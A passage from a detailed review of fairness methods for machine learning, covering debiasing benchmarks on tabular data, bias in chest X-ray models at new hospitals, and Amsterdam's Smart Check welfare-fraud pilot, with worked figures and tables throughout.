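| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |

Measured by these rates, adversarial debiasing reduced approvals for the advantaged group more than it increased them for the disadvantaged group. Fair-SMOTE increased approvals for the disadvantaged group by more than it reduced them for the advantaged group, but it also raised the disadvantaged group's average false positive rate from 22.9% to 27.9%. For a lender, those extra false positives would be loans to people who default.

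Chen and colleagues think their results differ from those for image models because of training errors. Their debiased models still made errors on 9% of the training data on average, so a fairness method could redistribute these errors, and the changes carried over to the test data.

They call the pattern "zero-sum", but another of their experiments suggests that much of the advantaged group's loss was unnecessary. MirrorFair, one of the eight methods, trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with the protected attribute switched, then combines their predictions. The researchers applied it only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks, while the disadvantaged group's selection rate was statistically unchanged in 31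 tasks and accuracy was unchanged in 28.

The gap in selection rates was wider in 16 tasks, as expected when the better-off group keeps its advantage. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. A welfare agency might be able to fund the extra point, but an employer with ten vacancies cannot hire an eleventh person, so hiring more people from one group means hiring fewer from another. The approach also applies a correction based on people's protected attribute, which discrimination law may not allow.

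### The case against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down can rarely be justified. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose the system recognises 70% of future cases among Black patients and 90% among white patients. The hospital can raise the rate for Black patients to 80% by classing more borderline Black patients as high-risk, but going further would cause too many false alarms. It could then close the remaining gap by levelling down, which here means lowering the rate for white patients to 80%. Among 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the system would miss another 100, and no Black patient would benefit.

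Equal opportunity permits this because it does not specify how high the true positive rates should be. A developer who wants to preserve accuracy will change the predictions the model is least sure about, in both groups, because those changes reduce accuracy the least. The two groups' true positive rates then converge at a value between the original rates. Raising the worse-off group's rate to match the better-off group's original rate would mean changing predictions the model is more sure about, which reduces accuracy more.

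Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people needlessly where good performance matters in itself, as in medicine. They add that it shows a lack of equal concern, can stigmatise the group it was supposed to help, and wastes an opportunity to fix the causes of inequality. They would keep measures of the gaps between groups as a warning sign, but have developers set a minimum acceptable rate for every group and improve results for any group below it.

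They count avoidable losses for the advantaged group as "levelling down" even when the disadvantaged group gains from other changes. When they ran standard fairness software on Adult and German Credit, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost, as in the 2025 benchmark. By their definition, the avoidable losses under MirrorFair were also levelling down.

One reply is that a gap between groups can itself be wrong. Cruz and Hardt (2023) note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that many people consider unequal error rates between equally deserving groups morally wrong. If a lender refuses creditworthy applicants from one group twice as often as those from another, members of the first group have a complaint even if their approval rate is high. This reply is most persuasive for jobs and other competitive goods, where one person's advantage reduces another's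 chances. It is much weaker for cancer screening, because missing one patient's tumour does not help anyone else.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

Cruz and Hardt asked whether complicated methods achieve anything beyond what is possible by training the most accurate model and setting a separate threshold for each group. They trained 11,000 models across 11 comparisons, mostly on datasets of 0.6 million to 2.3 million people from the 2018 American Community Survey. The main comparisons covered four racial groups and measured departures from equalized odds as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

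The researchers wanted to avoid two errors that had made threshold adjustment look worse than it was:

- Earlier studies had usually forced it to achieve exact equality, while allowing other methods to leave a small gap. Cruz and Hardt calculated the best thresholds for each permitted gap and compared methods at the same level.
- Some fairness methods had started from a better model. The researchers therefore took each debiased model's scores and chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing". It reveals how good the underlying scores are.

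For each dataset, the researchers picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. On three of the five survey datasets, the chosen model had been trained with a fairness method, but that method helped by producing more accurate scores. One of the better competing methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

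Theory predicts a result like this when the scores are close to the best the features allow, which modern methods can often achieve on tabular data. The experiments did not cover images or text, and they left out adversarial debiasing, so they do not prove that thresholds would beat it.

Cruz and Hardt also show how strict equality leads to levelling down. If a model distinguishes repayers from defaulters better in one group, exact equalized odds can require the lender to make some decisions about that group at random, so that decisions about both groups are equally unreliable. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions. Separate thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

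### Effects on other protected attributes

Correcting for one attribute can worsen a gap in another, as Chen and colleagues report from earlier benchmark work. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants of each sex from each of two ethnic groups, and decides to equalise approval rates between men and women by approving 30 more women:

| Applicants | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Men, Group A | 60 | 60 |
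| Women, Group A | 40 | 65 |
| Men, Group B | 40 | 40 |
| Women, Group B | 30 | 35 |

Men and women now have the same approval rate of 50%. But most of the women who had narrowly missed approval were in Group A, so the gap between the ethnic groups has grown from 15 points to 25. A lender that compared approval rates only by sex would miss this and report that it had removed the bias.

Debiasing for both attributes together can reduce this risk. Chen and colleagues tested seven methods on 12 tasks with two protected attributes, for a total of 84 comparisons. The most disadvantaged of the four combined groups had a significantly higher selection rate in 57 comparisons and a lower one in 4. The second most advantaged group did not benefit consistently, as its selection rate rose in 23 comparisons and fell in 25. The result for the most disadvantaged group differs from what Maheshwari and colleagues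 found in image and text models.

### Language models against conventional methods

A company could also give a table of applicants to a general-purpose language model instead of training its own classifier. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional debiasing methods with eight ways of prompting a language model on six tasks involving income, reoffending and credit default, each run three times. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each person's data as text, usually after 16 examples chosen to discourage bias.

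The conventional methods were better on average than prompting. Their accuracy was 11.1% higher in relative terms, their gaps in selection rates were 48.3% smaller, and they were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. The difference depended heavily on the task. On COMPAS, the average gap between men and women was almost the same (12.7 points for conventional methods and 13.1 for prompting), but the gap by race was 11.6 points for conventional methods and 38.9 for prompting.

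Larger models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result, although the researchers tested them only on the Adult dataset. Conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. The language models did worse even though these public datasets may have been in their training data, which would have given them an unfair advantage. Newer models may do better.

Earlier papers had been more positive about language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and of each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced samples of Adult to random ones, the average gap in selection rates for the eight prompting methods grew from about 5 points to 13. Part of the increase comes from different base rates, not worse predictions, since a perfect predictor would select men and women equally often in a balanced test set but far more men in the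 real data. The balanced figure is still misleading for an employer or lender whose applicants are not balanced.

Prompting with 16 examples also leaves most of the training data unused. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two smaller language models, continuing their training on all of the task's training data. This narrowed the difference. The fine-tuned models performed significantly better than conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance, but in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness. Cleaning the data with a conventional method before fine-tuning sometimes had a large effect. On COMPAS, it reduced the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's racial gap from 43.2 points to between 8.7 and 20.9, depending on the method.

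### Small, old datasets with disputed labels

Most tasks in these benchmarks reuse the same few datasets, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of tasks suggests. Of the 44 tasks in the 2025 study, 36 use Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, and four of Li and colleagues' six tasks use Adult or COMPAS. Twenty runs on different random splits show how much a result depends on the split, but not whether it would hold for people outside the dataset.

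German Credit describes only 1,000 borrowers from 1973 to 1975, so each test set in the 2025 study had 300 people. Cruz and Hardt left the dataset out of their comparison because it is small and old, and because coding errors make it impossible to recover borrowers' sex accurately. Eight of the 44 tasks nevertheless depend on borrowers' sex, as does the German Credit result that Mittelstadt and colleagues report.

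Cruz and Hardt also excluded COMPAS, citing biased measurement and label leakage, where the features contain information about the outcome that a model would not have in real use. The COMPAS labels also record arrests instead of crimes, so they can reflect differences in policing. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and few real decisions depend on predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The newer survey data are far larger, but predicting who has a long commute is also very different from deciding who gets a loan.

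Image benchmarks have similar problems. Recognising wavy hair is not a high-risk use. Tan and colleagues also warn that Waterbirds makes debiasing look too easy. On that dataset, DFR raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and an equalized odds score from 66.5 to 97.8 out of 100. On CelebA, it changed neither figure by more than 0.1.

Even a large, recent benchmark can rank methods wrongly if its test labels are biased. In the earlier example with mislabelled repayers, a benchmark based on the faulty records would rank the model that refused everyone in Group B above the better model, even if both had been carefully tuned.

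## Tests at new hospitals: debiased medical imaging models

Benchmark studies usually divide each dataset at random, so the test cases come from the same place as the training cases. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers train a model on one hospital's images and evaluate it on images from elsewhere. Chest X-rays have been studied most because several hospitals have released large collections that record patients' age and sex, though few also record race.

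### Missed disease in under-served groups

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three US collections, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 X-rays. They used MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the under-diagnosis rate, the share of X-rays showing disease that a model classed as "no finding".

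In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor should read first, more of these patients would wait too long. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. That result is less reliable because the sample of patients over 80 was small and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

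The models also classed healthy people as ill less often in the groups where they missed more disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective under-diagnosis, because random noise would have increased both kinds of error.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that a single threshold can produce the same pattern when disease is more common in some groups than others. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. A model that has learned this difference will classify more young women as healthy, including more of those who are ill.

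Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels could share any bias in the training labels. If doctors had missed disease in one group, a model that found it would appear wrong. They argued that no one could determine the cause of the gaps from these data, not that the models were fair. The cause matters because a developer can correct for differences in how common a disease is by adjusting thresholds or reweighting, but correcting for missed diagnoses probably requires experts to relabel the images.

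### How race or age can become a shortcut

Models can recognise a patient's race from medical images, though doctors generally cannot. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. On data from other sources, the models reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99.

The researchers could not find a simple explanation for how the models recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body size together reached about 0.65. The models still recognised race after the researchers removed information about bone density, and one ninth of an image was usually enough.

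Models can recognise race more easily in some kinds of image than in others. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at other institutions but did not predict race well there. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the original data.

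A model takes a demographic shortcut when it predicts a diagnosis from signs of a patient's group instead of signs of disease. Suppose that at one hospital, 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have an enlarged heart. An X-ray shows a slightly wide heart shadow, which is four times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives a risk of 63% for an older patient and 17% for a younger one. A model that estimates these risks and flags patients above 50% will flag only the older patient, so it will miss more of the younger patients who have the condition.

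Training rewards using age because the resulting estimates are correct at the training hospital. At another hospital, where 20% of younger patients have an enlarged heart, a younger patient with the same shadow would have a 50% chance of having one, but the model would still estimate 17%.

### Debiasing at the original hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, carried out the most direct test of whether debiasing survives a move to another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to recognise an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, or the absence of any finding. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

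- ReSample rebalances the groups in the training data.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly.
- DANN uses gradient reversal to remove information about the patient's group.
- CDANN does the same separately for patients with and without the diagnosis.
- Moving averages smooth the model's weights during training, without regard to group.

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of disease cases that the model missed. The researchers compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

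With ordinary training, gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 20 points, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it while keeping a similar AUC. Models tended to have larger gaps when their internal representations contained more information about the patient's group, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples the researchers highlighted.

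Yang and colleagues balanced the test set by age, race and disease to check whether different disease rates explained the gaps, as Bernhardt and colleagues had suggested. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

Debiasing had drawbacks that AUC did not measure. For the "no finding" task, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration differences between groups (correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). They also had lower F1 scores.

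Results for debiasing were less encouraging in an earlier comparison, even at the original hospital. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, tested seven fairness methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert against simple balancing, which repeats images from smaller groups until every group has equal weight in training. None of the seven beat balancing for the worst-off group on any measure. Three methods, including an adversarial one, could achieve equalized odds, but only with penalties strong enough to substantially reduce AUC and worsen calibration, with no gain for any group.

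The two studies disagree partly because they set different targets. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues aimed for equalized odds, while Yang and colleagues considered only missed disease. Yang and colleagues also searched many trained models for the best compromise, whereas Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues chose settings by the AUC of the worst-off group and then examined the effect of increasing the penalty.

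### What changed at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five other collections. These differed greatly in how common each diagnosis was and in how old the patients were:

| Collection | Location | Images | No finding | Collapsed lung | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
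| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | not recorded | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but they could still perform worse there than in Boston. A review of radiology systems, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that specificity, the share of healthy people correctly classed as healthy, fell by up to 24% in external tests.

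Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models remained the fairest. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and below 0.5 in another three.

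A simple equation explains how a fair model can become unfair:

new gap = original gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

In one example, a model trained on CheXpert, Stanford's chest X-ray dataset, missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, the rate of missed disease was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, creating a gap of about 3 points. Developers could not have expected debiasing by sex at Stanford to prevent this, because there was almost no gap to remove.

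### Choosing a model before seeing the new data

A developer often has to choose a model without any images from the hospitals that will buy it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the original data. They first excluded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then tested each rule's choice on 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute, and compared it with the fairest model for each combination.

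On average, the gap at new sites was smaller when the researchers chose the model whose representations contained the least information about the patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN, which tries to remove that information, also had the smallest average gap of the six training methods.

The heart example suggests that this happens because a small gap at one hospital may depend on that hospital's mix of patients and diseases. A model that encodes little information about patients' ages is less able to use a link between age and disease that does not hold at other hospitals.

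The rule improves results on average, but improvement at a particular hospital is not guaranteed. Yang and colleagues reported p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but these appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results. Drawing more resamples would make the p-values smaller without adding evidence from any new hospital. The evidence on race is especially limited because CheXpert was the only outside collection that recorded it. The researchers also used a simple linear classifier to measure how much information about patients' group remained, and Elazar and Goldberg's work on text showed that a weak test can easily miss such information.

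### Foundation models and the shared threshold

Many newer systems use foundation models, which developers train on large, broad datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. Gaps between demographic groups remain. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that under-diagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

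Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, asked whether such gaps arise because a model is worse at distinguishing ill from healthy patients in some groups, or because one threshold suits some groups better than others. They combined nine publicly available image models with 13 diagnoses to make 117 classifiers, and tested these separately in the two collections that record race:

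| Result | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant racial difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate, highest group minus lowest | 12 points | 6 points |

These classifiers detect disease, so a false positive is a false alarm. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, they typically detected 50% of disease in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. They also raised fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients (13% against 28%). The classifiers therefore missed more disease in Hispanic patients, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found, but the likely reason is that these patients received lower scores overall. That supports Bernhardt and colleagues' point about using a single threshold.

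Training on racially balanced data did not reduce the difference in false positive rates. The median difference was 9.6 points with balanced data and 9.3 points with an image model whose weights were random. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test new thresholds.

Separate thresholds for each race would mean using race in diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that combining attributes quickly increases the number of thresholds, and that small groups have too little data to set them accurately. A less intrusive option is to set thresholds by how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the back. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in under-diagnosis this way.

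Changing thresholds would not solve every problem, because AUC differed significantly by age within hospitals in 64 of the 117 classifiers. The lack of a significant racial difference in AUC does not prove that the classifiers performed equally well across racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical difference was 0.060, but a difference usually had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

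In the same study, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC when the researchers pooled the two hospitals' data into one test set, although none did within either hospital. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Yang and colleagues merged their outside collections for part of their analysis, so their results for age and sex could have the same problem.

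### Is it a fault to encode race or sex?

Yang and colleagues' selection rule treats information about a patient's group as a warning sign, but Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that trying to remove all of it is a mistake. If a disease is more common in women, with breast cancer the extreme case, its signs also reveal something about sex, so a model cannot discard everything related to sex without losing some of those signs.

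As in adversarial debiasing, removing group information across all patients leads to demographic parity, while removing it only among patients with the same diagnosis leads to equalized odds.

Parikh and colleagues tested both on CheXpert, after deleting half of the positive cases among women to create a large difference in disease rates. The table shows how well a new classifier could recover the patient's sex, and how unequally the models overestimated or underestimated risk for men and women:

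| Diagnosis and method | AUC for disease | AUC for sex | Equalized odds gap | Gap in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Sex removed across all patients | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Sex removed within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2 points | 7 points |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.98 | 9 points | 1 point |
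| Sex removed across all patients | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 points | 7 points |
| Sex removed within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1 point | 5 points |

Both methods narrowed the equalized odds gap with little loss of AUC, but made the risk estimates much less comparable between men and women. The X-ray results therefore support the researchers' warning about calibration better than their warning that removing information about sex across all patients widens error gaps. Error gaps did widen on four of their five tabular datasets, including Dutch census data, where the gap grew from 5 points to 31.

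They also proved that a model with group information removed within each diagnosis still satisfies equalized odds when disease rates change, provided the disease looks the same as before. Removing the information across all patients does not guarantee that demographic parity will survive such a change. This seems to favour CDANN over DANN at a new hospital, yet DANN did best in Yang and colleagues' external tests. New hospitals also have different scanners and labelling practices, which the proof does not cover. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier successes may have come from incomplete removal, which discourages a model from relying too heavily on group information, but they did not test this at a new hospital.

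A model can also encode an attribute without using it much. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the linear traces of patient characteristics from six foundation models' representations of MIMIC-CXR images. A classifier could distinguish Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing the traces of race lowered the AUC for diagnoses by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recognise, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing its traces lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018. Removing the traces of race together with those of related heart conditions did not narrow the racial gap.

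Even after the linear traces of race were gone, a neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91, so the models may have used race in more complicated ways. The average racial gap of 0.069 in diagnostic AUC may also be partly noise. In their own tests on MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.046 between the best and worst of four racial groups.

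How strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to which attribute has the largest performance gap. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a classifier recovered sex from a chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.93 and race with an AUC of 0.77, but the model's performance gap, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, was 1.6 for sex and 8.7 for race. This result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who compared models that encoded the same attribute to different degrees.

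The medical case for keeping demographic information in a model is strongest for age and sex, which directly affect anatomy and the risk of some diseases. It is weaker for race, which Gichoya and colleagues define as a social, political and legal construct. Yang and colleagues note that race may be related to disease indirectly, for example through income, and that such relationships can vary between places. A link between race and disease learned in Boston may therefore cause a model to make errors in another city. Evidence that a model encodes demographic information is a useful reason to investigate it, but a hospital still has to compare errors and calibration between groups on its own patients.

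### From stored images to patients

All these chest X-ray studies are retrospective. The researchers ran models on old images and compared the results with existing labels, which are often poor. Software produced the MIMIC-CXR labels from radiologists' written reports, and Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of the labels were right. They were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, so label errors may explain part of the measured age gap. Datasets also define "no finding" differently, so a gap can change at a new hospital even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

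Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues also compared predictions with deaths in hospital and length of stay. Patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often than the rest at the same predicted probability of having no finding. These outcomes depend less on the wording of a report, but doctors treated these patients without the model. Researchers therefore cannot tell from them whether a doctor would have noticed a disease that the model missed, or whether a fairer model would have led to earlier treatment and better health. To find out, they would have to introduce the model in hospitals and follow the patients.

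Such studies are also scarce in fetal ultrasound. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI in this field. Only 27 tested a model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and none tested a bias correction prospectively.

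## A welfare pilot: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a bias correction on real people in Smart Check, a system that screened welfare applications. The city found that its first model was biased against foreign nationals, reweighted the training data to correct this, and used the corrected model on incoming applications in 2023. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's code, documents and summary results.

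Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with serious errors. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains. The city projected the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

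### What the model learned from

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None of them was a protected attribute, and the city also tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

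Employees still decided the outcome of an application with that label. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, another would investigate it, and someone in a different department would make the final decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy". In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The training data therefore represented people caseworkers had already found suspicious, not the applicants the model would screen.

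The label was also vague. An application can merit investigation because of an honest mistake or a missing document, and the investigation may find nothing wrong. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

### Four measures of one model

The city ran its first bias test in May 2022, using applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

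Lighthouse Reports published detailed figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A "positive" here is a flag, which is bad for the applicant, whereas in the earlier lending example it was an approval.

| Measure | How to compute it | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
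| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not merit investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The underlying counts explain the disagreement. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not merit investigation, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. The rest follows:

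| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Merited investigation, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Merited investigation, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Did not merit investigation, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Did not merit investigation, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

The model flagged non-Dutch people more readily than Dutch people, whether or not they merited investigation. But according to the labels, 60% of non-Dutch people merited investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch people, so the flags on non-Dutch people were more often right. Both percentages are far above the 7% whom caseworkers normally flagged, so they don't reliably show how common problems were among ordinary applicants.

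The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigations can be distressing and it wanted the burden of unnecessary ones to fall evenly on each group. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measure concerns the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their overall effect on vulnerable people.

The false positive share was also easier to calculate, because the city needed only to check the flagged applications and count the applicants in each group. The false positive rate would have required outcomes for the unflagged applications too, and nobody had investigated most of those.

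The city's measure, the false positive share, understated the disparity among people who did not merit investigation. Non-Dutch people in that position were 70% more likely than Dutch people to be flagged (43.88% against 25.86%), but their false positive share was only 29% higher. The measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those who did merit investigation, who made up a larger proportion of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, equal to the Dutch share, and nothing else had changed, the false positive rates would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

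### Reweighting by nationality

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, much as Kamiran and Calders proposed. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. The reweighted data gave the model less basis for treating features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

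On the test applications, the targeted gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Other gaps remained or grew. The bias against men, which the city did not try to correct, persisted. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before reweighting, which increased the difference. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis had not covered parenthood.

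Whether reweighting was the right correction depends on why the labels differed between groups, and the city's comparison with caseworkers suggests one possible reason. Caseworkers, whose bias differed from the first model's, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Suppose that 250 Dutch and 250 non-Dutch people apply for benefits, and that 10 in each group have a real problem. Caseworkers refer all 20, along with 11 Dutch and 7 non-Dutch people who have no problem. In the resulting records, 10 of 21 Dutch cases (48%) and 10 of 17 non-Dutch cases (59%) merited investigation, although problems were equally common in both groups.

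A model trained on these records could become biased against non-Dutch people because caseworkers had been too suspicious of Dutch people. In that case, reweighting would remove a false association. But if problems really were more common among non-Dutch applicants, reweighting would make the model underestimate their risk and overestimate the risk of Dutch applicants. The city could have found out which explanation was right by investigating a random sample of applications, but its training data came only from people already under suspicion.

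### Was the trade-off unavoidable?

Lighthouse Reports compares the city's problem to whack-a-mole, saying that if the groups' true rates differ, reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. That claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems, under which several gaps can shrink together.

The first model's own figures can illustrate this. Suppose the city had found more informative features, and that the same 1,000 people in each group had then received these results:

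- Among non-Dutch people, the model flags 354 who merit investigation and 90 who do not.
- Among Dutch people, it flags 280 who merit investigation and 80 who do not.

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch people | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 8.4 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.2 points |
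| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |

Every gap between the two groups shrinks, even though 60% of one group and 47% of the other still merit investigation. The gaps shrink because the predictions are better, and reweighting alone was unlikely to improve the predictions.

With the data it had, Amsterdam probably faced a trade-off between its chosen measure and the false discovery rate. If a model flags non-Dutch people only on stronger evidence, it will usually drop the doubtful cases first, so the remaining flags are more reliable. This lowers the false discovery rate for non-Dutch people, which was already below the rate for Dutch people.

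No theorem shows that narrowing the nationality gap had to harm parents, although Lighthouse Reports describes that harm as part of an unavoidable trade-off between groups. The city did not include parenthood in its tests or look for a version of the model that narrowed the nationality gap without widening the gap between parents and non-parents, though it might not have found one.

### The live pilot

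The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register entry. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, so both gaps had reversed since the first test. The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer. Flagged applications were about as likely to merit investigation as those caseworkers had picked.

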